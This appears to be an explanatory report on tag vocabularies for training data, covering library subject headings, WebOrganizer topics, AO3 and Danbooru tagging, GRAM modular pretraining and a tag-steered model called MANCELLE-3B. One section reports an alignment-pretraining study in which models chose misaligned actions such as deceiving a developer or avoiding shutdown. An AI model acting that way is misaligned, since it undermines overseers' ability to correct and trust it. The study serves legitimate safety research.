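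Libraries generally add Homosaurus terms alongside the usual headings. *State Library Highlights Adoption of Homosaurus*, from the State Library of Oregon, gives the example of a 2023 publication on supporting LGBTQ2SIA+ students. Its Library of Congress subject heading was "Sexual minority students", and the library added "LGBTQ+ youth", which is probably closer to what a reader would search for.

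Adding terms by hand is slow. A consortium of public libraries near Chicago added them to 2,439 records in its first year. Emory University's libraries tried a faster method on about 4 million records. A library services company, Backstage Library Works, made a table matching existing headings to Homosaurus terms, and a program applied it to the whole catalogue.

The company had expected to change 15–20% of the records, but the program changed only about 5%. The program added 559,336 terms, of which 79.1% had an exact match in LCSH. Some of those terms still gave readers a new word to search for, such as "Bisexual people" where the record already had "Bisexuals", but many repeated an existing heading.

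The most common addition was "Gender identity", on 53,422 records. The table treated it as a broader term for "Men" and "Women", so a biography of a nineteenth-century woman writer could receive it even if the book didn't discuss gender identity. *The Sexual Scene*, a 1973 book covering marriage, abortion, homosexuality and pornography, had the opposite problem. Its only subject heading was "Sex customs—United States", so the program could derive only one term, "Sexual practices".

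LCSH also uses the single heading "Sex" for anatomy, behaviour and sexuality, while the Homosaurus has separate terms for each. No table can therefore show which term fits a given book. Tanaka and colleagues concluded that someone has to examine the item, and advised against relying on automation alone.

It is still uncertain whether such vocabularies help readers find more. The Emory team expected better searches, but it counted changes to records, not successful searches. In *Mitigating Bias in Metadata*, Hardesty and Nolan (2021) describe a small search tool they built at Indiana University without changing the records. Readers chose a Homosaurus term, and the tool searched the catalogue for the matching LCSH heading. Their feedback came from one library coordinator, who found the terms hard to put in context without an introduction to the vocabulary.

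Hardesty and Nolan warn readers that "transgenderism", one of their test terms, is offensive and outdated. The term came from the Homosaurus, so even a vocabulary made by the people it describes needs revision.

Developers of training data have an advantage over Emory because they hold the full text of every document and can have a labeller reread it. Emory's results show the risk of translating broad tags into detailed ones without rereading the documents.

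### How WebOrganizer arrived at 24 topics

Fan and colleagues took their tags, a list of 24 topics and a list of 24 formats, from a project called WebOrganizer. Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) describe in *Organize the Web* how they made the lists. Their main aim was to let developers see what was in a web corpus and decide how much of each kind of text to train on.

The researchers started with existing schemes, including the volunteer-run web directory Curlie, Google's advertising categories and Wikipedia's ontology, and also looked at the most common websites to draft broad definitions. They then had a large language model, Llama 3.1 405B, classify sample web pages, reviewed its classifications, and revised the definitions until they settled on the final lists.

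The team wanted few enough categories for people to take in, and enough documents in each to matter. Both aims make a small subject less likely to get its own category. Manufacturing, mining, agriculture and utilities became "Industrial". Mathematics went into "Science & Technology", philosophy and linguistics into "Literature", and geography and archaeology into "History". Among the formats, recipes went into "Tutorials". The team also merged comment sections with discussion forums because the model could not reliably tell them apart.

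One topic covers all religions and spirituality, and it makes up 4.8% of the corpus. Computing has three topics ("Software", "Software Development" and "Hardware"), which together make up 7.1%. The smallest topic, "Adult", makes up 1.1%, so by that standard any religion with a quarter of the religious text would have been big enough for its own tag. A team with other interests could have kept to 24 topics and divided religion instead of computing.

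The topic list has no "other" category. Under the instructions, the labeller chooses the best match or, if a page covers several topics, the most prominent one. The format list has something like a residual category, because "Spam / Ads" also covers pages with no apparent purpose. A page whose purpose the labeller fails to recognise could therefore be tagged "Spam / Ads".

Low confidence from the labelling model is some evidence that a page fits the tags poorly. On a set of 10,000 test pages, the large model was at least 75% confident of its topic for 86% of them and of its format for 79%. Wettig and colleagues then trained small classifiers to imitate it, and report that these matched its choice of topic on 93.5% of the pages where it was confident. That figure excludes the other 14% of pages, which would be the natural place to look for missing topics.

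The team used the lists to train billion-parameter models on different mixtures of topics and formats, and the best choice of both raised the average score on nine tests from 51.6 to 54.6. The mixture of topics chosen for two of those tests, one of knowledge and one of common sense, increased "Science & Technology" from 4.1% of the text to 25.5% and cut "Religion" from 4.8% to 3.2%. Subjects merged into one topic had to rise or fall together, so the method could not have shown that mathematics helped and environmental science did not, or the reverse.

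An automatic method would have had gaps too. The team also had a program sort the pages into 24 clusters of similar documents, and the clusters followed topic much more closely than format. The distinction between a news article and a product page would largely have disappeared if people had not insisted on it.

Wettig and colleagues acknowledge that reducing the web to a few categories can hide important things and misrepresent others. They say there are many valid ways to divide it, and suggest finer subdivisions and more than one label per page. Those changes would matter more in conditional training, where a broad topic also limits what operators can ask for.

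### Whether a model can make up for missing labels

Developers might reply that missing tags don't matter much, because models generalise. A model can learn about Sikhism without a Sikh tag, and it might recognise that quack cures resemble other harmful text. Two studies from 2026 give this reply some support, though neither used tags.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026), from AE Studio in collaboration with Anthropic, describes a method called GRAM. It is intended to train one model whose dangerous knowledge a developer could switch off. GRAM adds small modules to each layer of the model, one for each sensitive subject. A text about virology passes through both the main part of the model and the virology module. Training on that text always adjusts the module but only sometimes adjusts the main part, so much of what the model learns about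 virology ends up in the module. Deleting the module then removes much of that knowledge.

The method was tested on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a specialised body of code. Each made up about 0.25% of the training text. If 5% of WebOrganizer's religious text were Sikh, Sikh text would make up 0.24% of that corpus, so small size alone is not a reason to leave a subject out.

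Most experiments assumed that every document had a correct label. In one exception, the team removed half the labels at random. Ordinary filtering had to treat the unlabelled documents as harmless general text and train on them. GRAM ran them through every module at once and updated all the model's parameters.

The team compared how well each model predicted text on the sensitive subjects with how well an ordinary model did partway through training. A score of 0.60 means that the model did as well as the ordinary model had after 60% of its training, and a lower score is better on these subjects. With half the labels missing, filtering scored 0.85 and GRAM, with its modules deleted, scored 0.60. General ability was slightly lower with GRAM, at 0.96 against 0.99 with filtering.

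Roland and colleagues think the labelled documents made each module specialise, and that similar unlabelled documents then mostly changed the same module. They call this absorption but have not yet tested the explanation directly. If they are right, a labeller that misses half the documents on a listed subject may do less damage than you would expect from the number it misses.

A subject missing from the list has no labelled documents, so there would be no specialised module to absorb the unlabelled ones. Labels in the experiments were also missing at random, whereas a real labeller is more likely to miss particular kinds of document, such as those in a dialect or in unusually polite prose. Roland and colleagues describe errors of that sort as an open question, and add that Anthropic has not applied the method to its production models.

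A missing label also differs from a wrong one. GRAM treated unlabelled text as unknown. In the quack cures example, the labeller tags the cures "good", which gives the model direct evidence that they belong in that category. To avoid them with "good" pinned, the model would have to generalise against its own training data. A developer could reduce this problem by leaving a document untagged unless the labeller has positive grounds for calling it good, but would then have to decide what those grounds are.

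Conditional training updates the same parameters on every document instead of training a separate module for each tag, so what a model learns from an untagged text is available under every tag. This helps an operator who wants output on a subject without a tag and can describe it in the prompt, but it also makes a harm that has no tag harder to suppress.

Judging from a smaller GRAM experiment, a longer list of tags need not overload a model. The team trained models on children's stories and increased the number of topics with their own module from 4 to 20. General ability stayed about the same, while the score for deleted topics stayed between about 0.65 and 0.74, rising modestly as the number of topics grew. The stories were synthetic and came with topic labels, so the experiment did not include the work of labelling real documents consistently.

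### Removing text and adding examples

The other study concerns gaps in a model's training data. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) asked whether training a model on text about badly behaved AI makes it behave badly. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, then gave them scenarios with two possible actions, one of which was misaligned, such as deceiving a developer or avoiding shutdown.

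One model trained on ordinary web text. For another, the team used a list of blocked terms to remove most discussion of AI, along with negative portrayals of other intelligent machines, which came to about 9% of the main training data. Two more models trained on the ordinary text plus invented documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced similar scenarios and behaved either well or badly. The team wrote these documents to match one set of questions and held back a second set, drawn from a textbook, to see whether the effect would spread. The models chose the misaligned action this often:

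| Training text | Questions with matching documents | Held-back questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Examples of good behaviour added | 9% | 6% |
| Examples of bad behaviour added | 51% | 40% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing text, even though all the bad examples from the web stayed in the training data. Tice and colleagues point out that many of the added documents show an AI considering the harmful action and deciding against it. The model trained on filtered data had few examples of such situations, good or bad, to draw on when it had to choose.

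This suggests that listing harms in a tag vocabulary is not enough. If the developer marks what to avoid but the "good" text contains few examples of how to act in a difficult situation, pinning "good" gives the model little guidance. Results on the held-back questions suggest that examples can also help in situations they weren't written for.

That is weaker evidence that a model can cope with an unlisted harm. Both sets of questions covered the same broad risks, such as deception and power-seeking, so the held-back questions were new cases of familiar problems. The team also found that its good examples did not protect a model from emergent misalignment, which training on insecure code can cause.

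Choosing at random between two actions would give 50%, so the ordinary model's 45% may reflect indifference more than any leaning towards bad behaviour. Indifference is a less likely explanation for the 9%. The difference persisted after further training meant to make the models helpful and safe. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model that had read the good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary one. Reading the good examples lowered average scores on seven tests of general ability by 2–4 percentage points. The team could afford only one training run for each model.

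Researchers could test an incomplete list directly with fairly little compute, using models the size of Korbak and colleagues' and a corpus with three known harms, only two of them listed. One model would train with the omitted harm tagged "good", another with it untagged, and a third with it tagged "good" alongside added examples of better conduct in the same situations. With "good" pinned, the arithmetic predicts that the first model will produce the omitted harm about as often as it occurs in the "good" text. A much lower rate would mean that the model had generalized from the listed harms. Repeating the test with omitted harms that resemble the listed ones to different degrees would show how far that generalization extends.

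## Tags made by users and standardised by volunteers

Wettig and colleagues chose WebOrganizer's 24 topics before labelling their corpus, so any subject they left out had no tag. A site that lets people type their own tags has fewer such gaps, because a new subject gets a tag as soon as somebody names it, and that person usually knows something about it. Users can also give one item several tags, as cataloguers can with subject headings.

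### How the tags for a web page settle

Golder and Huberman (2006), in *Usage patterns of collaborative tagging systems*, studied Delicious, a site where people saved links to web pages and tagged them. In June 2005 they collected the full history of 212 popular pages, which people had bookmarked 19,422 times in total. For each page, they tracked each tag's share of all the tags applied so far. The shares varied at first but usually hardly changed after the first 100 or so bookmarks.

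To explain this, they borrowed a model of an urn that holds one red ball and one black. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this many times. If the urn holds r red balls and b black ones, then

p(next ball is red) = r / (r + b)

so every red ball makes another red one more likely. The share of red settles down because one more ball makes little difference to an urn that already holds hundreds. But it settles at a different value each time someone repeats the experiment. Starting from one ball of each colour, every final share between 0 and 100% is equally likely. If the first draw is red, the average final share of red rises from 1/2 to 2/3.

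If people imitate earlier taggers, the first few largely decide how everyone describes a page, and a stable set of tags may result as much from luck as from good judgement. Delicious showed users the most popular tags for a page. But Golder and Huberman found the same stability in rarer tags that the site did not show, so they suggested that shared knowledge also played a part.

Rader and Wash (2008), in *Influences on Tag Choices in del.icio.us*, tested the theory that people imitate one another's tags, using 30 pages and the roughly 12,000 people who had saved them. On just two of the pages, people were significantly more likely to choose a tag if others had already used it. On all 30, having used a tag on other pages raised a person's odds of choosing it at least tenfold. People mostly repeated their own tags, which makes the first taggers less important and the habits of the site's regular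 users more important. Judging by the pages they saved, many of those users had technical backgrounds.

Some users also contributed far more than others. Golder and Huberman took a second sample of 229 people with 68,668 bookmarks. The 36 heaviest users had more than 500 bookmarks each, at least 26% of the total, while the 39 lightest had fewer than 30 each and together supplied less than 2%. A model trained on all these bookmarks would learn what a tag means mainly from the heavy users.

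### Faults of free tagging

Free tagging has no cross-references to join synonyms such as "tv" and "television". Ambiguous words cause the opposite problem, since "apple" can mean a computer or a fruit. People also differ in how specific they are, so a programmer may tag a page "perl" where someone else would write "programming". Other tags, such as "toread" and "mystuff", describe the user's plans or possessions, and other people can't learn from them what the page is about.

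Many users leave out even an obvious tag. Rader and Wash report that 1,337 of the 3,060 people who had saved the Library of Congress's home page had tagged it "library".

Personal tags would be of little use in conditional training. A model could not learn much from the tag "toread" beyond what kinds of pages people save to read later.

### How the Archive of Our Own links tags

Fans began building the Archive of Our Own (AO3) in 2007 as a non-profit site for fan fiction, stories that reuse the characters or settings of existing works. They wanted to keep free tagging but reduce its faults. In AO3 News (2012), the volunteers who manage the tags explained why they had rejected the alternatives.

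A list of approved tags would require authors to request each new tag and wait. Fans of the web comic *Homestuck* were then inventing about five new pairings of characters a day, and many authors would probably have posted their stories untagged. If volunteers had to approve each tag before it appeared, they would become "the inadvertent gatekeepers of fandom". If nobody organised the tags, readers looking for stories about Sherlock Holmes and John Watson as a couple would have to search for "John/Sherlock", "Johnlock" and every other variant.

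AO3 instead lets authors type any tag and displays it as typed, while volunteers called tag wranglers link tags that mean the same thing. Julia Bullard called this arrangement a curated folksonomy.

If an author tags a story "a body swap with a twist", the tag appears on the story at once. It also enters a queue for the volunteer wranglers who look after that story's fandom, the community around a particular film, book or other work. A wrangler first decides whether the tag belongs to one fandom, like "The Force", or is a general idea, like "planets". The wrangler can then make the tag canonical, which adds it to the site's search filters and suggestions. Otherwise, the wrangler can link it to an existing canonical tag as a synonym or leave it unlinked.

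Nelson and Watson report in *Know the Difference* that volunteer wranglers linked a writer's own tag to the canonical tag "Body Swap". A reader who filters by "Body Swap" now finds the story, which still carries the writer's wording. Wranglers can also place a canonical tag above others that are related but not equivalent. For example, "Disability" is above "Deaf", so a search for "Disability" includes stories tagged "Deaf".

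Most tags that authors invent never become canonical. They are often one-off remarks, and a wrangler only has to check them off a list. Readers can still click on an unlinked tag or search for its text.

### Who makes a tag canonical

A single wrangler can make some tags canonical without consulting anyone. One wrangler told Price (2019), for *Fandom, Folksonomies and Creativity*, that tags for characters from the original work generally become canonical the first time an author uses them. Nelson and Watson describe a "Rule of 3" for other tags within a fandom, under which three different authors must use a tag before it becomes canonical, though the number can vary with the size of the fandom. Volunteers explained in AO3 News (2026) that tags for general ideas that belong to no fandom typically need review and discussion by the whole wrangling committee.

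The Rule of 3 works like literary warrant, because a tag needs evidence that writers use it. But the writers can be amateurs without a publisher. Three people can therefore get a new idea into the filters without asking anyone, if a volunteer wrangler recognises that their tags mean the same thing.

Under the guidelines, wranglers also should not make a specific tag a synonym of a general one, because that would erase a distinction the author made. *Retrieval of LGBTQ+ Recreational Reading Material* (Payne, 2018) quotes a stricter rule for national, ethnic, racial, sexual, gender and religious identities. Wranglers must not merge these terms unless they are "absolutely sure", and should leave alone any they do not recognise.

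Large fandoms have teams of wranglers, who discuss changes among themselves. A user who objects to a link, or whose fandom has waited more than a month for a canonical tag, can write to the site's Support committee, which refers the matter to the wranglers. Authors therefore control the wording of their tags but can only request changes to the links.

Committee members make major changes to the guidelines in three phases, with no fixed timetable. They discuss the problem, choose the solution that works in the widest range of cases, and then draft the new wording. One user who wrote to the committee in late 2025 had been following a proposal about fandom tags for several years, and it was still in the second phase in June 2025.

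### Growth and workload

In 2012 AO3 had close to 160 wranglers and more than half a million works. Nearly 5,000 fandoms had no assigned wrangler, but fewer than 300 of those had more than 20 works. Payne reports that the archive had more than three million works by 2018. A volunteer quoted in January 2026 said that works in Chinese alone had reached a million, nearly twice the size of the whole archive in 2012.

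Wranglers now have to clear their queues at least once every two weeks. Some spend an hour or two on small fandoms, while others spend ten hours or more on a busy fandom or a large project. If a tag is in a language they don't read, they send it to a translation team.

The volunteers' work grows more slowly than the archive because most new stories reuse old tags. The committee estimated in 2012 that a popular fandom might gain 100 stories in a day but only one new pairing. It also expected that if every wrangler quit, existing links would keep working and new tags would behave like those on any site with free tagging. An approved list would fare worse without its maintainers, because authors could not add new tags.

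### The decisions wranglers face

For *Classification Design*, Bullard (2017) took part in the wranglers' work and studied their mailing list, diaries and interviews. She calls the site "The Fanwork Repository", but Payne treats her account as a description of AO3. She looked closely at difficult decisions about names, what counts as a fandom, and the guidelines.

Superhero names are hard to standardise because several characters can share one. Dick Grayson was the first Robin, Batman's partner, but he later took another name and other characters became Robin. A story tagged only "Robin" could be about any of them. If wranglers link the tag to Dick Grayson, they will misfile stories about the other Robins, but if they leave it unlinked, fans looking for him will miss some stories he is in.

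The fandom label "Bandom" poses a similar problem. Fans have used it for a particular circle of bands that includes My Chemical Romance, but a newcomer might expect it to cover fiction about any band. A fan wiki had a flowchart to help people decide which bands belonged.

Bullard identified ten factors in such decisions, including ambiguity, respect for users' own choices, faithfulness to the original work, and inclusivity. The two technical factors were what the site would suggest as people typed and how much load a link would put on its servers. The ten factors could conflict, and the wranglers sometimes departed from their guidelines.

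She concluded that the wranglers' priorities matched the community's values and needs, and that the wranglers played an important role in creating any values or bias in the system. The choice of wranglers therefore matters, because a team with other priorities could follow the same guidelines and link the tags differently.

### Searching for LGBTQ+ fiction

Payne surveyed more than 150 LGBTQ+ adults about finding fiction to read for pleasure in AO3 and in library catalogues, and included a search exercise in each system. The respondents were generally comfortable with both, but they preferred AO3 for LGBTQ+ material and found its tags more useful than library subject headings.

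This is some of the most direct evidence that readers value a curated folksonomy, but it has two weaknesses. Payne recruited people through Tumblr and Twitter, where fans of AO3 were probably easy to find. The two systems also hold different books and stories. Same-sex couples are very common in fan fiction, so people might prefer to look for them on AO3 even if both systems used the same tags. To separate the effect of the labels from that of the contents, researchers could give one collection both kinds of label and ask randomly chosen readers to search with one or the other.

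### Image models trained on Danbooru tags

Developers of image generators have already trained models on a vocabulary that hobbyists made on Danbooru, a site where users post and tag pictures, mostly in the style of Japanese animation. The tags are short and literal, such as "1girl" for a picture with one female character.

*Towards the Automatic Anime Characters Creation with Generative Adversarial Networks* (2017), an early project, used a small part of a similar vocabulary. The researchers ran a program that could recognise 512 attributes in anime pictures and chose 34 of them as controls for their generator.

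Later developers used far more pictures. In *Illustrious*, Park, Koh and colleagues (2024) describe a series of models built on SDXL, a general image generator. They trained the first version on 7.5 million pictures and the second on 10 million, both with the original Danbooru tags. For the next two, they combined tags with sentences. They also list NovelAI's commercial generator, which they say was trained on Danbooru, and six other SDXL-based models that take tags as prompts, including Animagine XL and Kohaku XL. Another developer then built NoobAI-XL on Illustrious, using about 12.7 million pictures from Danbooru and a second site, e621, according to ThetaCursed, who runs a guide to the artists' styles that both models can imitate.

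The Illustrious team put the tags in a fixed order, beginning with the number of people and the characters' names. It added tags for each picture's period, from "oldest" to "newest", and for quality, from "worst quality" to "masterpiece". The quality tags were based on the scores pictures had received on the site, and roughly the top 8% were tagged "masterpiece".

The "masterpiece" tag is based on votes by Danbooru's users, so it reflects their tastes. Fanlore, a fan-written wiki, describes Danbooru as a site mainly for heterosexual men, where pictures of scantily clad women get far more votes than pin-ups of men. If so, a user who adds "masterpiece" to a prompt to get a well-drawn picture is also asking for what those men like. The team adjusted the scores for each picture's age and explicitness, which may have reduced the effect.

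Some of the usual faults of free tagging also appeared in the generated pictures. The tag "doctor" could mean a profession or a character of that name. Danbooru also has many more pictures of female characters than male ones, and the first version of Illustrious struggled when asked for a male doctor. The team dealt with this by removing unfocused tags and adding synthetic pictures. A list of tags also cannot easily express who is doing what to whom, which is one reason the later versions added sentences.

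Forbidding a tag worked only if the tag had been applied consistently in training. Developers of image models often leave out some tags at random so that the model doesn't rely on them too much. When the Illustrious team did this with tags for provocative content, the model sometimes produced such content without being asked. The team then kept those tags on every picture that had them, and reports that users could suppress the content by forbidding the tags. The team gives no figures, but the result fits the earlier argument that a model learns untagged examples as ordinary material.

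### Aliases and implications as training rules

Image boards of this kind have two main rules for connecting tags. An alias merges two tags that mean the same thing. An implication adds a broader tag automatically, so if "cat ears" implies "animal ears", every picture with the first tag also gets the second. On one such board, according to *help:bur notice*, a user who wants an alias or implication files a request, which opens a forum topic where others discuss it and vote. The *Danbooru Full Wiki Dataset* makes Danbooru's aliases and implications available as training data, along with 189,161 wiki entries from June 2024.

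Both rules affect what a model learns. An alias gives it one tag with many examples instead of two with fewer. An implication can prevent the problem of the unmarked default, because every profile tagged "women scientists" would automatically get the tag "scientists" too.

AO3's links between tags would help a model in the same way only if a developer applied them to the data. The links exist in the archive's search system, and each story keeps only the tags its author typed. A developer could train on those tags, the canonical tags, or both.

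A hobby site's rules can also carry its prejudices. Fanlore reports that Danbooru requires users to tag characters by "biological sex", so a trans woman such as Bridget, from the game series *Guilty Gear*, gets the tag for a boy. A model trained on those tags would learn to group pictures of her with pictures of boys. Fanlore adds that the site has a "male focus" tag but deleted "female focus". The remaining tag marks men as the exception, whereas library headings for jobs more often mark women that way.

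### When Danbooru changes a tag after training

Danbooru's users keep revising tags after developers have copied them. *common style tags recognized by illustrious and other danbooru based models*, a guide for people who use these models, gives the example of "anime screencap", which Danbooru renamed "anime screenshot" after the Illustrious team had trained its model. According to the guide, it is unclear whether the new name works or whether the model only understands the word "anime".

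An alias from the new name to the old one would solve this without retraining, but somebody has to maintain the table of aliases. Users do part of this work by sharing lists of tags for particular dates. *danboorue621 autocomplete tag lists incl aliases krita ai support* estimates that Illustrious knows Danbooru's tags up to about June 2024 and NoobAI up to October 2024. NoobAI's data from e621 is older, so the model does not recognise a character from a game released later that year.

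Developers can also maintain their own vocabulary. NovelAI has a tag for each year, such as "year 2014", and others that select a whole dataset. It has also renamed some tags because its prompts use the vertical bar as a command, so users have to know both Danbooru's names and NovelAI's exceptions.

### How Danbooru's vocabulary spread

Danbooru's tags are used well beyond anime, largely because programs can now apply them to any picture. These programs learn only the common tags. According to *Danbooru2021*, a guide to a dataset of the site's pictures, one program covers the 7,112 most frequent tags and another the top 6,000. Rare tags are therefore lost when a program does the labelling, even if users have defined them carefully.

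Wagner and Cetinic (2025), in *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, examined the 40,000 most downloaded models on CivitAI, a site where people share image models and small add-ons that adapt them. They could identify the labelling system for about 11,000. More than 70% of these matched Danbooru's vocabulary, and 14% matched the main alternative. Of the models made to imitate real people, 42.6% included tags derived from Danbooru.

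The vocabulary has many sexually explicit terms and comparatively few for nature or art history. About half of the models whose training captions could be read had at least one tag from the vocabulary's "sex" category. Wagner and Cetinic argue that automatic labelling with these tags spreads the norms of a niche community. But the people who made the models also chose the pictures, so the tags are only part of the explanation.

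Newer systems often hide the tags behind ordinary sentences. *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions* (2026) describes a caption-writing model instructed to treat image-board tags as anchors and work them into prose. *Lens* (2026) describes a general image model whose prompt-rewriting instructions protect tags such as "1girl" and "cowboy shot". A user who writes in plain English may never learn that the hobbyists' categories had any influence.

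Developers can avoid this inheritance. For *oboro* (2025), a model for anime studios, the developers used pictures with verified rights and generated their own captions, after finding that a popular tagging program produced unsuitable lists of tags. But they still added quality tags, based on another program's ratings of how good the pictures look.

### The power to merge tags

Free tagging lets people use any words they want without a committee's approval, but it gives power to the people who decide which words mean the same thing. On AO3 these are volunteers, and on some sites they are whoever votes.

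Voting can still concentrate power in the most active users. Nelson and Watson compared AO3 with E-Hentai, a site for sexually explicit comics, where users vote on tags and gain more voting power by taking part. Delicious also favoured its most active users, but E-Hentai makes their advantage a formal rule. One E-Hentai guideline makes female the default for a lone character of uncertain gender.

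Decisions to merge tags are also harder to see than decisions to leave something off a list. Anyone can read an approved list and notice that a subject is missing, but an author whose tag has become a synonym still sees it on the story and may never check where it leads. AO3 publishes its current links, but tracing how they have changed takes more work. For *Fan-Fiction and AO3 Free-Form Tagging Practice*, Bestard Lorigados (2022) had to compare copies of the site's pages saved by the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine between 2013 and 2022.

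The thesis calls the wranglers' decisions to make tags canonical, merge them or remove them "political acts". One of its diagrams shows "Disability Issues" and "Disabilities" changing from separate tags under "Disability" to synonyms of it. "Disabilities" is only the plural, but an author might use "Disability Issues" to mark a story about discrimination or access, rather than any story with a disabled character.

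Suppose 500 stories carry the tag "Disability Issues" and 9,500 carry "Disability". Golder and Huberman thought that minority tags could survive alongside popular ones, and these two coexist until volunteers merge them. If a developer then trains a model on canonical tags alone, the 500 stories become 5% of "Disability", and an operator can no longer ask for them separately. A dated record of every merger would make such losses easier to notice.

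## Vocabularies extracted from a model instead of written by people

AO3's volunteers can make a new tag canonical at any time, but a developer who leaves a tag off a hand-picked list may have to restart training to add it. Castillo and colleagues call this the problem of pre-committing. Their answer, MANCELLE-3B, takes its tags from inside another language model. They want a vocabulary broad enough that an operator can describe any target by combining tags.

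Nobody wrote this list by hand, but the team still had to make many choices that determined what went into it.

### From 65,536 features to 844 tags

A language model represents each token it reads as a long list of numbers, called activations. The individual numbers seldom have a clear meaning. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild the whole list from a large stock of patterns, called features, using only a few of them at a time:

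h ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + a_N d_N

Here h is the list of activations, b is a constant, each d is the pattern for one feature, and each a is that feature's strength. For any one token, nearly all the strengths are zero. To find out what a feature tracks, researchers read the passages in which it is strongest. Some features track a recognisable subject, such as loans, while others track several unrelated things or nothing that people can name.

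Castillo and colleagues used a ready-made autoencoder with 65,536 features, built for Google's open model Gemma 3 4B. They cut their training corpus into segments of 128 tokens, ran each one through Gemma, and recorded every feature that became active anywhere in it. A typical segment had more than a thousand, far too many to use as tags, so the team narrowed the list:

| Step | What remained |
|---|---|
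| Original autoencoder | 65,536 features |
| Filter by frequency and quality | 16,261 features |
| Merge near-synonyms | 4,304 clusters |
| Group related clusters | 1,714 clusters |
| Select clusters under a cap | 844 units, covering 7,208 features |

The frequency filter dropped features active in fewer than 0.001% or more than half of segments. For quality, the language model GPT-5.6 Luna read a description of each feature and its strongest examples, and rejected features that seemed inconsistent or low-level. The team then grouped features with similar descriptions, and a program chose the clusters that best covered the corpus while leaving no more than 100 active in a segment.

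Each of the 844 units works as one tag and is active whenever any of its features is active. The median unit has five features and the largest has 176.

### A separate input for the tags

Korbak and colleagues put their tags in the same stream as the text, but MANCELLE-3B has an encoder that processes the tags and a decoder that generates the text. The decoder uses the encoder's output but cannot change it, so a user's words do not alter the operator's tags.

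In training, the encoder received between 1 and 48 active tags for each segment, and up to 48 more marked as absent. The team computed these tags from the very segment that the decoder was about to predict, so they gave away part of the answer. If Y is the segment, C the text before it and F the tags, the most that the tags can save in average loss per segment is

I(Y; F | C) = H(Y | C) − H(Y | C, F)

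where H is the uncertainty that remains about Y given whatever follows the bar. The decoder can make this saving only by using the tags, so it learns to depend on them. To increase the saving, the team cut documents at 15% of the boundaries between segments and joined on the continuation of another document, which made the earlier text a poorer guide. In a smaller model, this made steering 12.2% stronger at the highest setting.

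These tags can carry information that someone reading their 844 descriptions would probably not expect, including which answer to a test question is right. An earlier version of the model scored 92% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, when the team gave it tags computed from the correct answers. The final version scored 35% without that help.

If nobody sets any tags, the decoder predicts which ones the next segment should have and passes them to the encoder. The default therefore depends on the context, as it does in an ordinary model.

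### Steering with one sentence

Operators can find the units relevant to a concept without searching through all 844 by hand. One method takes 144 example texts, half of which express the concept, and identifies the units that distinguish that half. Another needs only a sentence describing the concept, such as "financial terms and concepts related to loans and mortgages", which a program compares with every unit's description to find the best matches.

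Matching descriptions alone gave settings that hardly resembled those fitted to examples. Their cosine similarity was 0.03, on a scale where 1 means the settings point the same way and 0 means they are unrelated. The team then trained a small correction on other concepts, which raised the similarity to 0.41.

To test the steering, the team used 100 concepts with ten unrelated instructions each. GPT-5.6 Luna rated every reply from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction, and fluency. The comparison models received the concept through a prompt, in ordinary words:

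| Model and method | Concept | Instruction | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| MANCELLE-3B, tags fitted to examples | 1.31 | 1.79 | 0.97 |
| MANCELLE-3B, one-sentence description | 1.14 | 1.80 | 0.93 |
| Pythia 2.8B, prompt | 0.45 | 1.85 | 1.22 |
| Pythia 2.8B, fine-tuned to follow such prompts | 1.61 | 1.95 | 1.08 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, prompt | 1.19 | 1.97 | 1.57 |
| SmolLM3 3B, prompt | 1.21 | 1.98 | 1.45 |

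MANCELLE-3B's lead over prompting Qwen and SmolLM3 is within the noise. Its replies were much less fluent than theirs, though those two models had trained on more than 20 times as much text. Pythia, whose training was closer in scale to MANCELLE-3B's, expressed the concepts best of all after fine-tuning on the same steered conversations. Castillo and colleagues point out that this comparison favours Pythia because its instructions took the same form in training and in the test. Still, a developer who only wants strong steering may not need tags in pretraining. The argument for the separate input is that it resists interference. When the team added text meant to undo the steering, MANCELLE-3B kept more of the steering than the fine-tuned Pythia did.

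The uncorrected matching method also scored 1.10 for concepts, only slightly below the corrected version, though its text was less fluent. Similarity to the fitted settings therefore only weakly predicts how well a description will steer.

In one sample, the model was asked why Kobe beef is so expensive while a one-sentence description strongly steered it towards loans and mortgages. It compared the price to the balance on a corporate loan and wrongly stated that the beef typically comes from Argentina.

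The method handles negation badly. When the team tried to suppress a concept by describing it in negative terms, the model wrote about it more. Describing the concept itself and then reversing the resulting settings worked much better, so operators who want to forbid a subject should do that instead.

MANCELLE-3B did worse than the ordinary fine-tuned Pythia on tests of general ability. It scored 35.0% on MMLU, while Pythia scored 38.6%. On a combined score for six tests, where 0 means random guessing, MANCELLE-3B scored 0.317 and Pythia 0.338. Castillo and colleagues attribute the gap to training on the same text nearly ten times over. But repetition can't easily explain why their smaller model, with 412 million parameters, had a combined score of only 0.154, when an ordinary model of similar size that trained on the same documents for the same number of steps scored 0.221.

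### Whose categories the units contain

The paper's appendix has sample texts for three concepts but no section listing the 844 units, so a reader can't tell from the paper alone whether Sikhism or quack medicine has a unit. The team has released its feature data, so outsiders can look for gaps. The steps that produced the list show where such subjects could have been left out.

The corpus was FineWeb-Edu, a set of web pages selected for educational value. Its parent collection kept only pages that a program had identified as English, according to *GneissWeb* (2025), which documents another dataset built from the same source. Llama 3 70B then rated pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, and a smaller model learned to imitate its ratings. Keeping only pages that scored at least 3 removed about 92% of the collection, according to *EngGPT2* (2026).

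Filters of this kind change the balance of subjects. *Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering* (2025) found that food and dining made up similar shares of English and Romanian web text before filtering. The English filter reduced that share and the Romanian one increased it, so the result depended on what the labeller rated as educational. MANCELLE-3B may have fewer or broader units for cooking as a result. This is only an inference, though the last selection step did favour clusters that covered this corpus well.

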